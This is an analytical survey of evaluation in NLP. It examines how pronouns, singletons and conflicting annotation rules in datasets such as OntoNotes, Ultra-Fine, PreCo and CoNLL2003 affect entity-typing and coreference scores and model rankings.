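A system can often type a name without reading the rest of the sentence. The spelling may be enough, as in "Saatchi & Saatchi Co.", or the system may have learned in training that Macau is a place. The head word of a nominal mention is usually one of its types, so "a reporter" has the type "reporter". But when Choi and colleagues checked a sample of the labels that their program had taken from head words, they found that only about 80% were right. Some of the errors came from phrases such as "parts of capital", which the program labelled "part".

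A pronoun reveals little beyond number and sometimes gender. "She" is almost certainly a person, but only the surrounding text can show whether she is a judge or a defendant. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, "They have been asked to appear in court to face the charge", the rest of the sentence is enough to support the types "accused", "suspect" and "defendant". In another, "Bill robbed John. He was arrested", the best evidence that "he" is a criminal is in the previous sentence, which a system that processes one sentence at a time cannot use.

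Names also need context if their types have to fit the passage, a requirement that Gillick and colleagues called context-dependent typing and applied to OntoNotes. For example, someone looking for news about Clint Eastwood as a mayor has no use for articles about his films. Freebase's labels for OntoNotes included most of the right types but just as many wrong ones. Stored knowledge about a name therefore provides candidate types, and a model needs the context to choose between them.

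The OntoNotes annotators used the parent type when in doubt. If an article never reveals what "she" does for a living, the correct label is therefore just "person", and a system that guesses "politician" makes an error. Ultra-Fine encourages more specific answers because its crowd workers had to propose specific types even for pronouns. The same pronoun in the same sentence could therefore have one correct type in OntoNotes and five in Ultra-Fine.

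### How many pronouns each dataset contains

| Test set | Pronouns | Other mentions |
|---|---|---|
| FIGER | None | Mostly names |
| BBN | None | Names, common nouns and numeric expressions |
| OntoNotes with fine types | 6.78% in one version, none in another | Names and many common nouns |
| Ultra-Fine | About 40% | About 38% nominals and 22% names |

The version of BBN that Abhishek and colleagues used for typing has no pronouns, even though the original corpus has "Pronoun Coreference" in its title. Ultra-Fine has so many because Choi and colleagues took noun phrases from a parser and added the mentions found by a coreference system, which has to look for pronouns.

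The 6.78% reported by Abhishek and colleagues covers only mentions in which every word is a pronoun, so it includes "his" but not "his explanation". They also printed 20 mentions drawn at random from the OntoNotes test set. Two are pronouns ("his" and "it"), five are names, two are dates and eleven are common-noun phrases such as "volatility", "any means" and "this institution". The sample is small, but it suggests that common nouns account for much more of the difference between OntoNotes and FIGER than pronouns do. Some of these phrases, such as "this institution", also depend on earlier sentences for their meaning.

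### What happens when the pronouns are removed

Abhishek and colleagues report that removing pronouns from the OntoNotes test set raised the performance of all the feature-learning models by "around 3%". These are the neural models, including their own joint model and Attentive. From this we can estimate how well the models did on the pronouns themselves. Let *q* be the share of pronouns, *S* the score on the whole test set, *R* the score without pronouns and *P* the score on pronouns alone. Then:

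- *S* = *qP* + (1 − *q*)*R*
- *P* = *S* − (*R* − *S*) × (1 − *q*)/*q*

With *q* = 0.0678, the factor (1 − *q*)/*q* is 13.75. A gain of 3 points from removing the pronouns therefore means that the score on pronouns is about 41 points below the overall score. The paper doesn't specify whether "3%" means 3 points or 3% of the old score, or which score it refers to, so here are the four possibilities for the joint model:

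| Meaning of "3%" | Strict accuracy on pronouns (0.522 overall) | Micro-F1 on pronouns (0.633 overall) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 3% of the old score | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The formula is exact for strict accuracy and approximate for micro-F1. The estimates are also sensitive to rounding. If the unrounded gain was between 2.5 and 3.5 points, micro-F1 on pronouns could be from 0.15 to 0.29. But even at 0.29, the joint model did far worse on pronouns than on other mentions.

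This does not show that pronouns caused the reversal. The reported gain does not cover AFET, because AFET uses hand-designed features, and the paper doesn't give AFET's score without pronouns. If AFET also gained 3 points, it would still be ahead. AFET leads the joint model by 0.031 in strict accuracy on the whole test set. For pronouns alone to account for that lead, AFET would have to be at least 46 points more accurate on them (0.031 / 0.0678). In micro-F1 the required advantage is about 19 points, which is more plausible, but nobody has reported such an advantage. AFET also reads only the current sentence, and it did worse than the joint model on "/person", the type that most uses of "he" and "she" should receive. Pronouns could still have helped AFET if many of them were "it" or "this" with the label "/other".

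Attentive trails AFET by 0.080 in strict accuracy on OntoNotes, and pronouns can't be the only cause. For pronouns to account for the whole gap, AFET would have to be 118 percentage points more accurate on them, which is impossible. At least 0.012 of the gap must come from other mentions.

The low scores on pronouns may also be partly due to how the dataset was built. The training labels came from a program that linked mentions to a knowledge base, which has no entry for pronouns such as "she", so the models probably saw very few pronouns in training. The annotators also labeled whole documents, while the models had to type each pronoun from a single sentence.

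### A component that helps only with pronouns

Some parts of a typing system help only with certain kinds of mention. Xiong and colleagues describe one in *Imposing Label-Relational Inductive Bias for Extremely Fine-Grained Entity Typing*. Most neural systems at the time computed one vector for the mention and another for its context, then joined them end to end. This works for names, but the vector for "he" contains almost nothing that helps choose a specific type.

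Their module instead uses the mention to search the context:

1. It converts the mention vector into a vector *m* of the same size as the vectors for the words in the sentence.
2. It compares *m* with each of those word vectors and gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
3. It takes the weighted average of the word vectors, which represents the part of the context most relevant to the mention, and combines this with *m* to form a new vector *r*.
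4. It outputs *g* × *r* + (1 − *g*) × *m*, where each element of *g* is a learned number between 0 and 1.

Xiong and colleagues expected *g* to reduce the weight of the mention when it is uninformative, as a pronoun usually is. They tested the module on the Ultra-Fine development set in two systems, Choi and colleagues' original one and their own, which also learns which types occur together. These are the F1 scores:

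| System | Pronouns | Other mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' system | 35.8 | 32.0 |
| The same with the module | 38.2 | 32.8 |
| Xiong and colleagues' system without the module | 38.6 | 36.8 |
| The same with the module | 39.3 | 36.5 |

The module adds 2.4 points on pronouns in the first system and 0.7 in the second. On other mentions, it raises the score by 0.8 points in one system and lowers it by 0.3 in the other. Xiong and colleagues also plotted precision against recall for the two groups, which shows the trade-off across a range of cut-offs for predicting a type. They report that the module consistently improved the pronoun curves and maintained performance on the others.

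How useful the module appears depends heavily on the cut-off. Both systems give each type a probability and normally predict those above 0.5. With that cut-off, the module raised the second system's F1 on the whole development set from 34.0 to 36.6. The scores in the table use the best of 50 cut-offs for each entry, which nearly eliminates the gain. Much of the 2.6 points therefore seems to have come from the model predicting more types, which is consistent with its recall rising from 25.0 to 28.7 while its precision fell from 53.2 to 50.5.

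Papers use different versions of OntoNotes. The version Xiong and colleagues used had no pronouns, so they left the module out when they tested their system on it. Their OntoNotes result therefore doesn't measure the module's effect, and a researcher who had developed the module on that version could reasonably have discarded it as useless.

Even with the module, Xiong and colleagues' system still mistyped some pronouns. For "Her status was uncertain for Wimbledon, which begins June 23", the annotators chose types including "athlete" and "tennis player", but the system predicted "artist". Getting this right requires knowing what Wimbledon is. In a sentence about a man who treated wounded soldiers for eight years, the system labelled the man a soldier, apparently because it typed someone else in the sentence.

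### Scores for names, pronouns and nominals

More training data for pronouns is another possible remedy. Knowledge bases and head words supply labels for names and nominals but hardly any for pronouns. *Ultra-Fine Entity Typing with Weak Supervision from a Masked Language Model* (Dai, Song and Wang, 2021) uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to label all three. The method inserts a short phrase with a blank next to the mention, as in "they and some other ___", and uses BERT's predictions for the blank as types. In a sentence about clinics and AIDS, the top prediction was "patients". The paper labels 3.7 million pronouns from news text this way, along with the names and nominals in the existing training data.

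They then compared three systems based on BERT. The first learned only from Ultra-Fine's hand-labelled examples. The second also learned from the existing automatic labels, and the third added the new labels and a further round of training on its own confident predictions. Their F1 scores by kind of mention are:

| Training data | Names | Pronouns | Nominals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled examples only | 50.8 | 47.4 | 34.3 |
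| Plus labels from knowledge bases and head words | 52.5 | 48.6 | 38.6 |
| Plus labels from BERT and further training | 56.3 | 53.4 | 43.5 |

The older automatic labels added 4.3 points for nominals, 1.7 for names and 1.2 for pronouns. We would expect this pattern if head words are the most useful source. The final step added 4.9 points for nominals, 3.8 for names and 4.8 for pronouns.

The full system also has higher precision and recall than the other two on all three kinds of mention. Ultra-Fine's scores average precision and recall over mentions, so the full system would stay ahead for any mix of these names, pronouns and nominals. This is much stronger evidence than a higher overall score alone that the full system is better.

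Nominals score lowest even though they contain a type word. The head word usually gives only one type, while Ultra-Fine's annotators agreed on about five per mention, and even the full system's recall on nominals is only 38.9%. Pronouns are easier in one respect, because "person" is correct for nearly every "he" or "she" and earns partial credit. The average score on pronouns can therefore be fairly high even when a pronoun's specific type is hard to work out. Ultra-Fine's hand-labelled training examples also include many pronouns, and its annotators saw only one sentence, just as the systems do. OntoNotes differs in both respects, which probably helps to explain why pronoun scores there were so much worse.

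On OntoNotes, Dai and colleagues applied their method only to nominals, so those results don't test the new pronoun labels. They report a smaller improvement there than on Ultra-Fine, and suggest this is because OntoNotes has fewer types and fewer labels that depend on context, such as "criminal" or "speaker". The improvement is smaller when measured against the best earlier systems, which the full system beat by 4.3 points of loose macro-F1 on Ultra-Fine and by 0.9 on OntoNotes. But compared with a BERT system without the new labels, it gained about the same on both datasets, at 4.5 and 4.6 points.

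### Rare mentions and newer language models

Stored knowledge should help most with famous names and least with obscure ones. Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2025) tested this on Ultra-Fine in *All Entities are Not Created Equal*. The training text of most language models is secret, so they estimated how common each mention is from its number of Google search results. To check this estimate, they removed mentions from ten sentences each and asked three language models to fill them in. The probability that the models gave to the correct words rose with the number of search results, with rank correlations of 0.87 for BERT, 0.65 for BART and 0.85 for a small Llama model (1 would be perfect agreement).

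They then sorted the test mentions into four groups and compared several typing systems. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B are general language models, prompted with 15 worked examples. Box4Types and LITE were trained for typing. Box4Types represents types as regions of a space, so that "actor" can lie inside "person". LITE turns each candidate type into a statement and predicts whether it follows from the sentence. The last four columns give F1.

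| Group and typical mention | Mentions | Average length in tokens | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B | Box4Types | LITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rarest): "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force" | 301 | 11.63 | 37.4 | 39.9 | 37.2 | 45.6 |
| 2: "Left fielder Carl Crawford" | 301 | 4.35 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 37.8 | 46.4 |
| 3: "The Polish government" | 300 | 2.67 | 40.7 | 43.2 | 39.7 | 47.3 |
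| 4 (most common): "the film" | 1,095 | 1.18 | 46.6 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 54.2 |

All four systems do worst on the rarest mentions. Deshmukh and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of several sizes, and the larger ones showed the same pattern. They conclude that systems with extra knowledge about types, such as Box4Types and LITE, are considerably more robust to rarity than plain language models. The results fit that conclusion for LITE, which loses 8.6 points from the most common group to the rarest, but not for Box4Types, which loses 12.9. Llama loses 9.2 points and Qwen3 loses 9.0.

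The groups differ in the kinds of mention they contain as well as in rarity. The rarest mentions include long descriptions as well as obscure names. The most common group must contain most of the pronouns, since about 800 of the 2,000 test mentions are pronouns, which are short and extremely frequent on the web. Some of the gap in scores between groups may therefore be due to the kind of mention. The scores by type support this. Between the rarest and most common groups, Llama's F1 rises by 17.8 points on general types such as "person" but by only 2.6 on ultra-fine types. If missing knowledge about obscure names were the main cause, we would expect a large gap on specific types as well.

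In the same table, Qwen3 leads Box4Types on the three rarer groups and on the whole test set (45.7 to 44.8), but Box4Types leads on the most common group. Box4Types could come out ahead overall on a test set with more mentions like those in that group. Separate scores for names, nominals and pronouns would show whether pronouns explain its lead there.

### Pronouns in puzzles and in ordinary text

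Even among pronouns, the choice of examples can change which system scores highest. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test of coreference resolution, is a set of puzzles in which changing a word or phrase changes what a pronoun refers to. In "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", "he" is Jim. If "yelled at" becomes "comforted", "he" is Kevin. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, so the solver needs to know something about how people behave. Researchers had assumed that a system that could solve these puzzles would also do well on ordinary pronouns.

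Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, tested that assumption, and Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, a doctoral thesis, discusses the results further. They converted each dataset to the same format, in which a system sees a pronoun and two candidates and must choose the one it refers to. They compared Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model with 32 worked examples in its prompt, with Maverick, a smaller system trained for coreference on OntoNotes. These are the accuracies:

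| Dataset | Source of the pronouns | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | Ordinary text | **0.96** | 0.87 |
| OntoGUM | Ordinary text | **0.90** | 0.84 |
| PreCo | Ordinary text | **0.94** | 0.88 |
| ARRAU | Ordinary text | **0.90** | 0.87 |
| GAP | Ordinary text | **0.88** | 0.77 |
| KnowRef | Altered forum posts | **0.87** | 0.73 |
| DPR | Puzzles | 0.78 | **0.82** |
| SuperGLUE WSC | Mostly puzzles | 0.73 | **0.77** |
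| Original Winograd set | Puzzles | 0.71 | **0.82** |
| Winogrande (people only) | Puzzles | 0.60 | **0.80** |

Which system wins depends on the source of the pronouns. Maverick wins on all five sets of ordinary text, and Llama wins on all the puzzle sets except KnowRef, which is closer to ordinary text because it consists of altered versions of real forum posts. The reversal also depends on which systems we compare, since a smaller Llama model generally beat an older rule-based system on both kinds of pronoun. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and stronger models may have since closed the gap on ordinary text.

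Llama's training data may have included some of the answers. By one estimate, up to 30% of the original Winograd puzzles appear in the training text of similar models. But there is almost no sign of such leakage for Winogrande, where Llama's lead is largest.

Maverick also had an advantage, at least on OntoNotes, because it was trained on the same kind of data. When Porada and Cheung tested a version trained on PreCo instead, accuracy on OntoNotes was 0.71 rather than 0.96, well below Llama's 0.87. Maverick's wins on PreCo, ARRAU and GAP are more informative because the version in the table was not trained on those datasets.

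Porada and Cheung also tested whether Llama was failing to use clues such as gender and grammatical number, which help with ordinary pronouns but never with Winograd puzzles. Adding the correct gender of each candidate to the prompt for ARRAU raised accuracy only from 0.86 to 0.87, and adding the correct number lowered it to 0.85. Failure to use these clues therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem. Porada and Cheung suggest that the puzzles may suit language models because the right answer is the name that best replaces the pronoun, and choosing it is close to the word prediction the models are trained to do.

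A better clue is how often the text mentions the person or thing the pronoun refers to. Porada and Cheung built a combined system that used Maverick's answer if Maverick had linked the pronoun to more than one other mention, and Llama's answer otherwise. It matched or beat the better of the two on every dataset in the table except OntoNotes and KnowRef. Maverick is thus relatively strong on pronouns for a text's main characters, and Llama on pronouns for people the text mentions only once or twice. A single score for all pronouns would not show this difference.

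## Annotation conventions: what counts as a mention and as a correct answer

Maverick did much worse on OntoNotes pronouns when trained on PreCo instead of OntoNotes. PreCo consists of texts from reading-comprehension exams, so some of the drop may come from differences in language. But PreCo's annotators also followed different rules about what to mark and what to link. A system learns these rules from its training data, so when the test set follows different rules, some answers that would be correct under the training set's rules count as errors.

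Toshniwal, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *On Generalization in Coreference Resolution*, give an example from Character Identification, a dataset of television dialogue. The character Chandler Bing denies that he talks in a certain way, which he repeatedly calls "that". Their model grouped these references together, which is correct under the OntoNotes rules. But the annotators of Character Identification marked only mentions of people, so the group counted as a mistake.

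### Entities mentioned only once

Datasets also differ in how they treat singletons, the entities that a document mentions only once. OntoNotes annotators did not mark them, while PreCo annotators did. In LitBank, a collection of literary extracts, annotators marked them only if they belonged to one of six types: people, organisations, facilities, locations, vehicles and geopolitical entities such as countries.

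Coreference papers usually report the CoNLL score, which has nothing to do with the CoNLL2003 dataset. It is the average of three F1 scores that compare the system's groups of mentions with the annotators' groups. One of the three, B³, works mention by mention:

- B³ recall = the average, over all true mentions, of (mentions shared by its true and predicted groups) / (size of its true group)
- B³ precision = the average, over all predicted mentions, of (mentions shared by its true and predicted groups) / (size of its predicted group)

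Take the sentence "John left a suitcase in Oslo because he was tired". Suppose that three systems all link "he" to "John" and differ only in which singletons they output. These are their B³ F1 scores under the three sets of rules:

| Output | OntoNotes rules | LitBank rules | PreCo rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| John + he | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| John + he; Oslo | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| John + he; Oslo; a suitcase | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

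Each system gets a perfect score under one set of rules and a much lower score under another, although all three resolved the only pronoun correctly. Deleting every singleton (a group with only one mention) before scoring would fix the scores in the OntoNotes column, but a system that never learned to output singletons cannot easily add them.

Toshniwal and colleagues collected eight datasets to see how well coreference models transfer. Two of them, GAP and the Winograd puzzles, have labels only for selected pronouns. The other six differ widely in their singletons:

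| Dataset | Text | What annotators marked | Singletons as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | News, conversation, web and religious text | Entities and events mentioned at least twice | 0% |
| WikiCoref | Wikipedia | No singletons | 0% |
| Character Identification | Television dialogue | People | 6.4% |
| LitBank | Literature | Six entity types | 19.8% |
| Quiz Bowl | Trivia questions | Authors, titles, characters and answers | 26.0% |
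| PreCo | Reading-comprehension exams | All entities | 52.0% |

The same neural model was trained separately on OntoNotes, LitBank and PreCo, without any Quiz Bowl data. The table below shows each version's results on Quiz Bowl. The last column gives the overall score when the model receives the correct mentions and only has to group them.

| Training data | Overall | Entities mentioned more than once | Singletons | Overall, correct mentions given |
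|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 36.4 | 43.9 | 0.4 | 52.5 |
| OntoNotes plus predicted singletons | 40.1 | 44.4 | 14.4 | 70.4 |
| LitBank | **50.5** | 41.2 | **44.9** | 70.2 |
| PreCo | 46.5 | **50.3** | 28.8 | **77.3** |

The LitBank-trained model has the best overall score but is the worst at entities mentioned more than once, where it trails the PreCo-trained model by 9.1 points. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute nearly all of its lead to better detection of mentions. LitBank and Quiz Bowl restrict annotation to similar types of entity, so a model trained on LitBank has learned to ignore many of the expressions that the Quiz Bowl annotators left unmarked. The last column supports this explanation, since the PreCo-trained model leads by 7.1 points when both models are given the correct mentions. The PreCo-trained model is therefore the better choice for finding which expressions refer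 to the same thing, even though it comes second on the usual score.

The row with predicted singletons shows an attempt to repair the OntoNotes training data. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a mention detector on OntoNotes and took the 60,000 highest-scoring phrases that the annotators had not marked. They added these as singletons to the 156,000 annotated mentions in the training data. This raised the overall score on Quiz Bowl by 3.7 points. The score on repeated entities rose by only 0.5 points, so most of the gain came from the singletons.

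The average over all eight datasets rose from 60.3 to 61.8. Scores fell only on GAP, by half a point, and on Character Identification, from 58.7 to 55.6. The larger drop may have the same cause as the Chandler Bing error, since a model that outputs more singletons of every kind will make more mistakes on a dataset where only people are annotated.

Annotated singletons can also help a model learn to link mentions. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Singletons and Mention-based Features in Coreference Resolution via Multi-task Learning*, point out that training on OntoNotes penalises a model equally for proposing a real singleton and for proposing a meaningless string of words. In the sentence about John, "a suitcase" would be as wrong as "in Oslo because", which makes it harder for the model to learn what a mention is.

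OntoGUM follows the OntoNotes rules but comes from a corpus, GUM, whose annotators did mark singletons (entities mentioned only once). Training the model to detect these singletons as an extra task raised its CoNLL score on OntoGUM from 65.5 to 67.6. A version that also learned entity types reached 68.2, and it improved on the baseline on OntoNotes (from 65.9 to 67.8) and WikiCoref (from 53.0 to 55.6). Detecting singletons earns no credit on any of these test sets, so the gains must come from better handling of repeated entities.

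Missing singletons may also have caused a recent ranking reversal. Grenander, Cohen and Steedman (2025), in *Efficient Seq2seq Coreference Resolution Using Entity Representations*, compared two versions of a system built on the same language model. One version reads the whole document at once. The incremental version reads about 100 tokens at a time and cannot revise its earlier decisions. Each was trained and tested on the same dataset:

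| Version | OntoNotes | LitBank |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | **82.0** | 78.2 |
| Incremental | 79.6 | **80.7** |

Under the OntoNotes rules, the incremental version has to predict whether the text will mention John again when it first processes "John". If the prediction is wrong, it misses the mention or adds one that doesn't count. Under the LitBank rules, it can mark John whether or not the text mentions him again. The OntoNotes scores fit this explanation, because the incremental version loses mainly recall. On CEAF, the part of the CoNLL score that compares whole entities, its recall is 70.1, compared with 77.3 for the non-incremental version, while precision is almost the same.

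Grenander and colleagues then added the 60,000 predicted singletons to the incremental version's training data. Its score on the OntoNotes development set rose from 79.3 to 80.5, still below the whole-document version's 82.4. They found that some of the predicted singletons were wrong, so real ones might have helped more. The lack of singletons explains why the incremental version loses on OntoNotes but not why it wins on LitBank. LitBank's documents are more than four times as long on average, and reading in short pieces may suit long documents.

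### Which expressions can refer to the same thing

Even without singletons, coreference datasets conflict. Porada, Olteanu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models*, left singletons out and compared seven datasets: OntoNotes, PreCo, OntoGUM, LitBank, ARRAU (news and conversation), MMC (television dialogue) and Phrase Detectives (Wikipedia, fiction and technical text). They studied four types of mention that annotators treat differently:

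| Type | Example | OntoNotes rule | PreCo rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | "trees", used twice in a passage about trees in general | Link only to a pronoun or definite phrase, or in a headline | Link |
| Nested | "himself" inside "he himself" | If both have the same head word, mark only the larger phrase | Mark both |
| Compound modifier | "Taiwan" in "Taiwan authorities" | Mark only certain proper nouns | Mark any modifier |
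| Copular | "I" and "his little girl" in "I will always be his little girl" | Do not link | Link |

OntoNotes annotators could also link a verb to a later noun phrase, such as "grow" to "the growth", which PreCo's rules exclude.

To see where a model's losses come from, Porada and colleagues define two gaps. Let *f* be a model's score, *X* the test set of the dataset it was trained on, and *X̂* the test set of another dataset. *Xₜ* and *X̂ₜ* are the mentions of type *t* in each. Then:

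- Aggregate generalisation gap = | *f*(*X*) − *f*(*X̂*) |
- Type generalisation gap = | *f*(*Xₜ*) − *f*(*X̂ₜ*) |

The score for a type is B³ with the averages taken only over mentions of that type. If the gap for generics is much larger than the aggregate gap, generics account for more than their share of the loss.

The formulas compare one model on two test sets, but the gaps that Porada and colleagues report compare two models on one test set, one trained on that dataset and the other elsewhere. This is a fairer comparison, because both models face the same text. They trained a system called LingMess separately on OntoNotes, PreCo and Phrase Detectives. These are the B³ F1 scores of the first two versions on the PreCo test set:

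| Mentions | Number | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25,983 | 64.2 | 76.3 | 12.1 |
| Generic | 3,520 | 12.0 | 70.5 | 58.5 |
| Nested | 1,760 | 11.6 | 55.9 | 44.3 |
| Compound modifier | 2,163 | 5.0 | 77.1 | 72.1 |
| Copular | 1,410 | 0.8 | 63.7 | 62.9 |

The four types make up about 34% of the mentions, if no mention belongs to two types. A system that left out all of them but made no other mistakes would have a recall of about 66% and an F1 of about 79. The rules alone could therefore lower a system's F1 by up to 21 points, more than the 12-point gap between the two models.

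Counting singletons makes the gap on PreCo much wider. Porada and colleagues also report CoNLL scores, in which the PreCo-trained model leads by 12.6 points (77.1 to 64.5). Toshniwal and colleagues, who counted singletons, found a gap of 43.5 points between their models (87.8 to 44.3). The two teams used different coreference systems, but both built them on the language model Longformer-large, so singletons probably account for most of the difference between the two gaps.

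The annotation conventions also conflict when a model is trained on PreCo and tested on OntoNotes. On the OntoNotes test set, the PreCo-trained model has higher recall on generic mentions than the OntoNotes-trained one (52.9 against 47.0), but its precision is much lower (8.1 against 63.8) because it also links many generics that OntoNotes annotators did not mark. It predicts 1,158 mentions in copular links, while the annotators marked only 12. PreCo's annotators would have accepted one of these links, which connects a guest in a studio with "Professor Zhou Hanhug" in a sentence stating that the guest is the professor.

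Across all seven test sets, the better model for generics depends on the rules. These are B³ F1 scores, with the OntoNotes-trained model first:

| Test set | All mentions: OntoNotes-trained / PreCo-trained | Generic mentions: OntoNotes-trained / PreCo-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | **79.5** / 52.9 | **54.1** / 14.0 |
| OntoGUM | **65.7** / 51.4 | **20.4** / 7.3 |
| Phrase Detectives | **69.8** / 56.9 | 8.3 / **42.9** |
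| LitBank | **66.3** / 47.0 | 5.7 / **16.5** |
| ARRAU | **57.8** / 51.2 | 7.3 / **48.4** |
| MMC | **57.3** / 51.0 | 16.6 / **53.0** |
| PreCo | 64.2 / **76.3** | 12.0 / **70.5** |

The OntoNotes-trained model is better at generics only on OntoNotes and OntoGUM, the two datasets that follow the OntoNotes rules. It is worse at them on the other five, whose texts range from novels to television dialogue. An overall score would hide this weakness, because the model leads overall on every test set except PreCo. On ARRAU, about 15% of the mentions are generic and the model's overall lead is under 7 points, so a larger share of generics could put it behind.

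Two datasets can follow the same annotation rules and still label particular cases differently. A program created OntoGUM by converting another corpus to the OntoNotes rules, but it removed some links between a phrase and a pronoun inside it. In "a Bart station all its own", for example, "its" refers to the station, but when a model trained on OntoNotes made this link, the scorer counted it as an error. Porada and colleagues checked the nested mentions that models had apparently got wrong in OntoGUM and found that many were of this kind.

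### Are rankings safer than scores?

Porada and colleagues argue that conflicting annotation rules can undermine rankings as well as scores, even when both models face the same test set and the same rules. In their view, a ranking is also a measurement, and it is valid only if the test set measures the ability we care about and little else.

Porada develops the argument in a chapter of his thesis, using concepts from the social sciences. The ability to resolve coreference is a construct, something we cannot observe directly and must infer from scores on annotated text. It is contested because researchers define coreference in different ways. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. If two coreference datasets rank the same models differently, they lack convergent validity, and we cannot assume that either ranking reflects the ability in general.

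LingMess and LinkAppend, a much larger system with 13 billion parameters, were both trained on OntoNotes. LinkAppend has the higher CoNLL score on OntoNotes (83.3 to 80.9), OntoGUM (70.7 to 66.7) and four of the other five test sets. LingMess leads on the fifth, LitBank, by 65.5 to 64.3.

Porada and colleagues tentatively suggest that LingMess won on LitBank because it predicts fewer mentions. On most datasets this lowers its recall. But LitBank annotates only six types of entity, which leaves out many things that a model trained on OntoNotes would mark, so a model that marks less makes fewer errors. LingMess may therefore have benefited from learning the OntoNotes rules less thoroughly.

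The results on the other datasets are consistent with this. On OntoNotes, the two systems have almost the same B³ precision (81.6 for LingMess and 82.0 for LinkAppend), but LingMess has lower recall (77.6 compared with 83.2). On OntoGUM, recall is 59.3 for LingMess and 65.0 for LinkAppend. Still, LingMess's 1.2-point lead on LitBank's ten test documents could be due to chance. When Toshniwal and colleagues trained and tested their model on ten different splits of LitBank, its score varied from 77.2 to 80.8. The explanation could be tested by deleting both systems' predictions outside the six types and scoring them again. If it is right, LinkAppend should then score higher than LingMess.

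LinkAppend also kept its lead on six of the seven datasets, even though the datasets' annotation rules conflict. Rankings seem fairly stable when both systems were trained on the same data, since they tend to break the test set's rules in the same places. Rankings are less trustworthy when the systems were trained on different datasets, as in the Quiz Bowl comparison, or when one system marks many more mentions than the other.

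All of this evidence is correlational, as Porada and colleagues acknowledge. Models do badly on types of mention that the datasets treat differently, but the datasets also differ in topic, style and annotation quality. An automatic parser identified the four types in most of the datasets and will have made some mistakes. PreCo's guidelines are not public, so its rules had to be inferred from the published description and the data. Annotating the same documents under two sets of rules would be a much stronger test, because only the rules would change.

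Scoring models only on what all datasets share would not fully solve the problem either. Porada and colleagues note that it isn't always clear whether a dataset includes a given phenomenon, and that researchers would still have to decide what coreference means. They suggest comparing datasets that differ as little as possible.

### Conflicting rules in named entity recognition

Entity recognition has the same problem. LDC's *English entities guidelines v5.6.6* count "Joe Smith", "the guy wearing a blue shirt", "he" and "him" as four mentions of one person. The guidelines of the research group MaiNLP (2024), which build on CoNLL2003, cover only names. A system that followed the MaiNLP guidelines perfectly would return only "Joe Smith". Scored under the LDC rules, it would have 100% precision but 25% recall, for an F1 of 0.40.

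Datasets also give the same word different types, as with nationality words. The official CoNLL-2003 task page, *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, lists types for people, organisations and locations, plus a miscellaneous type, MISC, for all other names. MISC is thus similar to "/other" in entity typing. According to the definitions that Zhan and colleagues drew from the official guidelines, it includes nationalities and adjectives formed from names.

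In a copy of CoNLL2003 on Hugging Face, the sentence "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb." has "EU" labelled as ORG and both "German" and "British" as MISC. OntoNotes has a separate type, NORP, for nationalities and religious or political groups. If a system gave the CoNLL2003 answers and we scored them under the OntoNotes rules, only "EU" would be correct. The system's F1 on this sentence would be 0.33, even though it found all three names.

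We could fix this example by converting NORP to MISC before scoring. Converting MISC to NORP would not work, because MISC also covers languages and events, which have their own types in OntoNotes, and we cannot tell from the label alone which type a word belongs to. Converting NORP to MISC would not suit every dataset either. For example, *System response guidelines 1.2*, written for a 2021 competition on Slavic languages, classes "Ukrainians" as a person mention, whether the word refers to the whole nation, some of its people or an organisation.

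### Giving language models the guidelines

A system trained on a dataset can learn its conventions from thousands of examples. A language model that receives only a list of types has to guess them. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, tested whether adding the original human guidelines to the prompt would help. They used three biomedical datasets, with 100 documents from each and the usual strict scoring. These are the F1 scores without and with the guidelines:

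| Dataset | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.55 |
| BC5CDR | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| BioRED | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.53 |

Every score rose, by far the most on NCBI Disease, where GPT-5's precision rose from 0.45 to 0.78 and its recall from 0.48 to 0.68. The gain was probably largest there because the dataset's types are hard to guess from their names. It distinguishes specific diseases, classes of disease, diseases that modify another noun, and composite mentions such as "breast and ovarian cancer", while BC5CDR has only chemicals and diseases. A low score without guidelines therefore doesn't show that a model knows little about diseases.

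GPT-5 came first, Gemini second and DeepSeek third on all three datasets, with or without the guidelines. With them, GPT-5's lead over Gemini grew from 6 to 10 points on NCBI Disease but shrank from 13 to 9 on BioRED.

The ranking can change if only one model gets the guidelines. On NCBI Disease, DeepSeek with guidelines scores 0.55, while GPT-5 without them scores 0.46. A paper that gave its own system detailed instructions and its competitors only a list of types could therefore report a large improvement that had nothing to do with the models.

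How much a model reasons before answering also matters. Kim and colleagues ran each model family with more and with less reasoning, always with the guidelines. If we compare DeepSeek's reasoning model with Gemini on its minimum setting, the order depends on the dataset:

| Dataset | DeepSeek, reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | **0.55** | 0.48 |
| BC5CDR | 0.64 | **0.70** |
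| BioRED | 0.53 | **0.66** |

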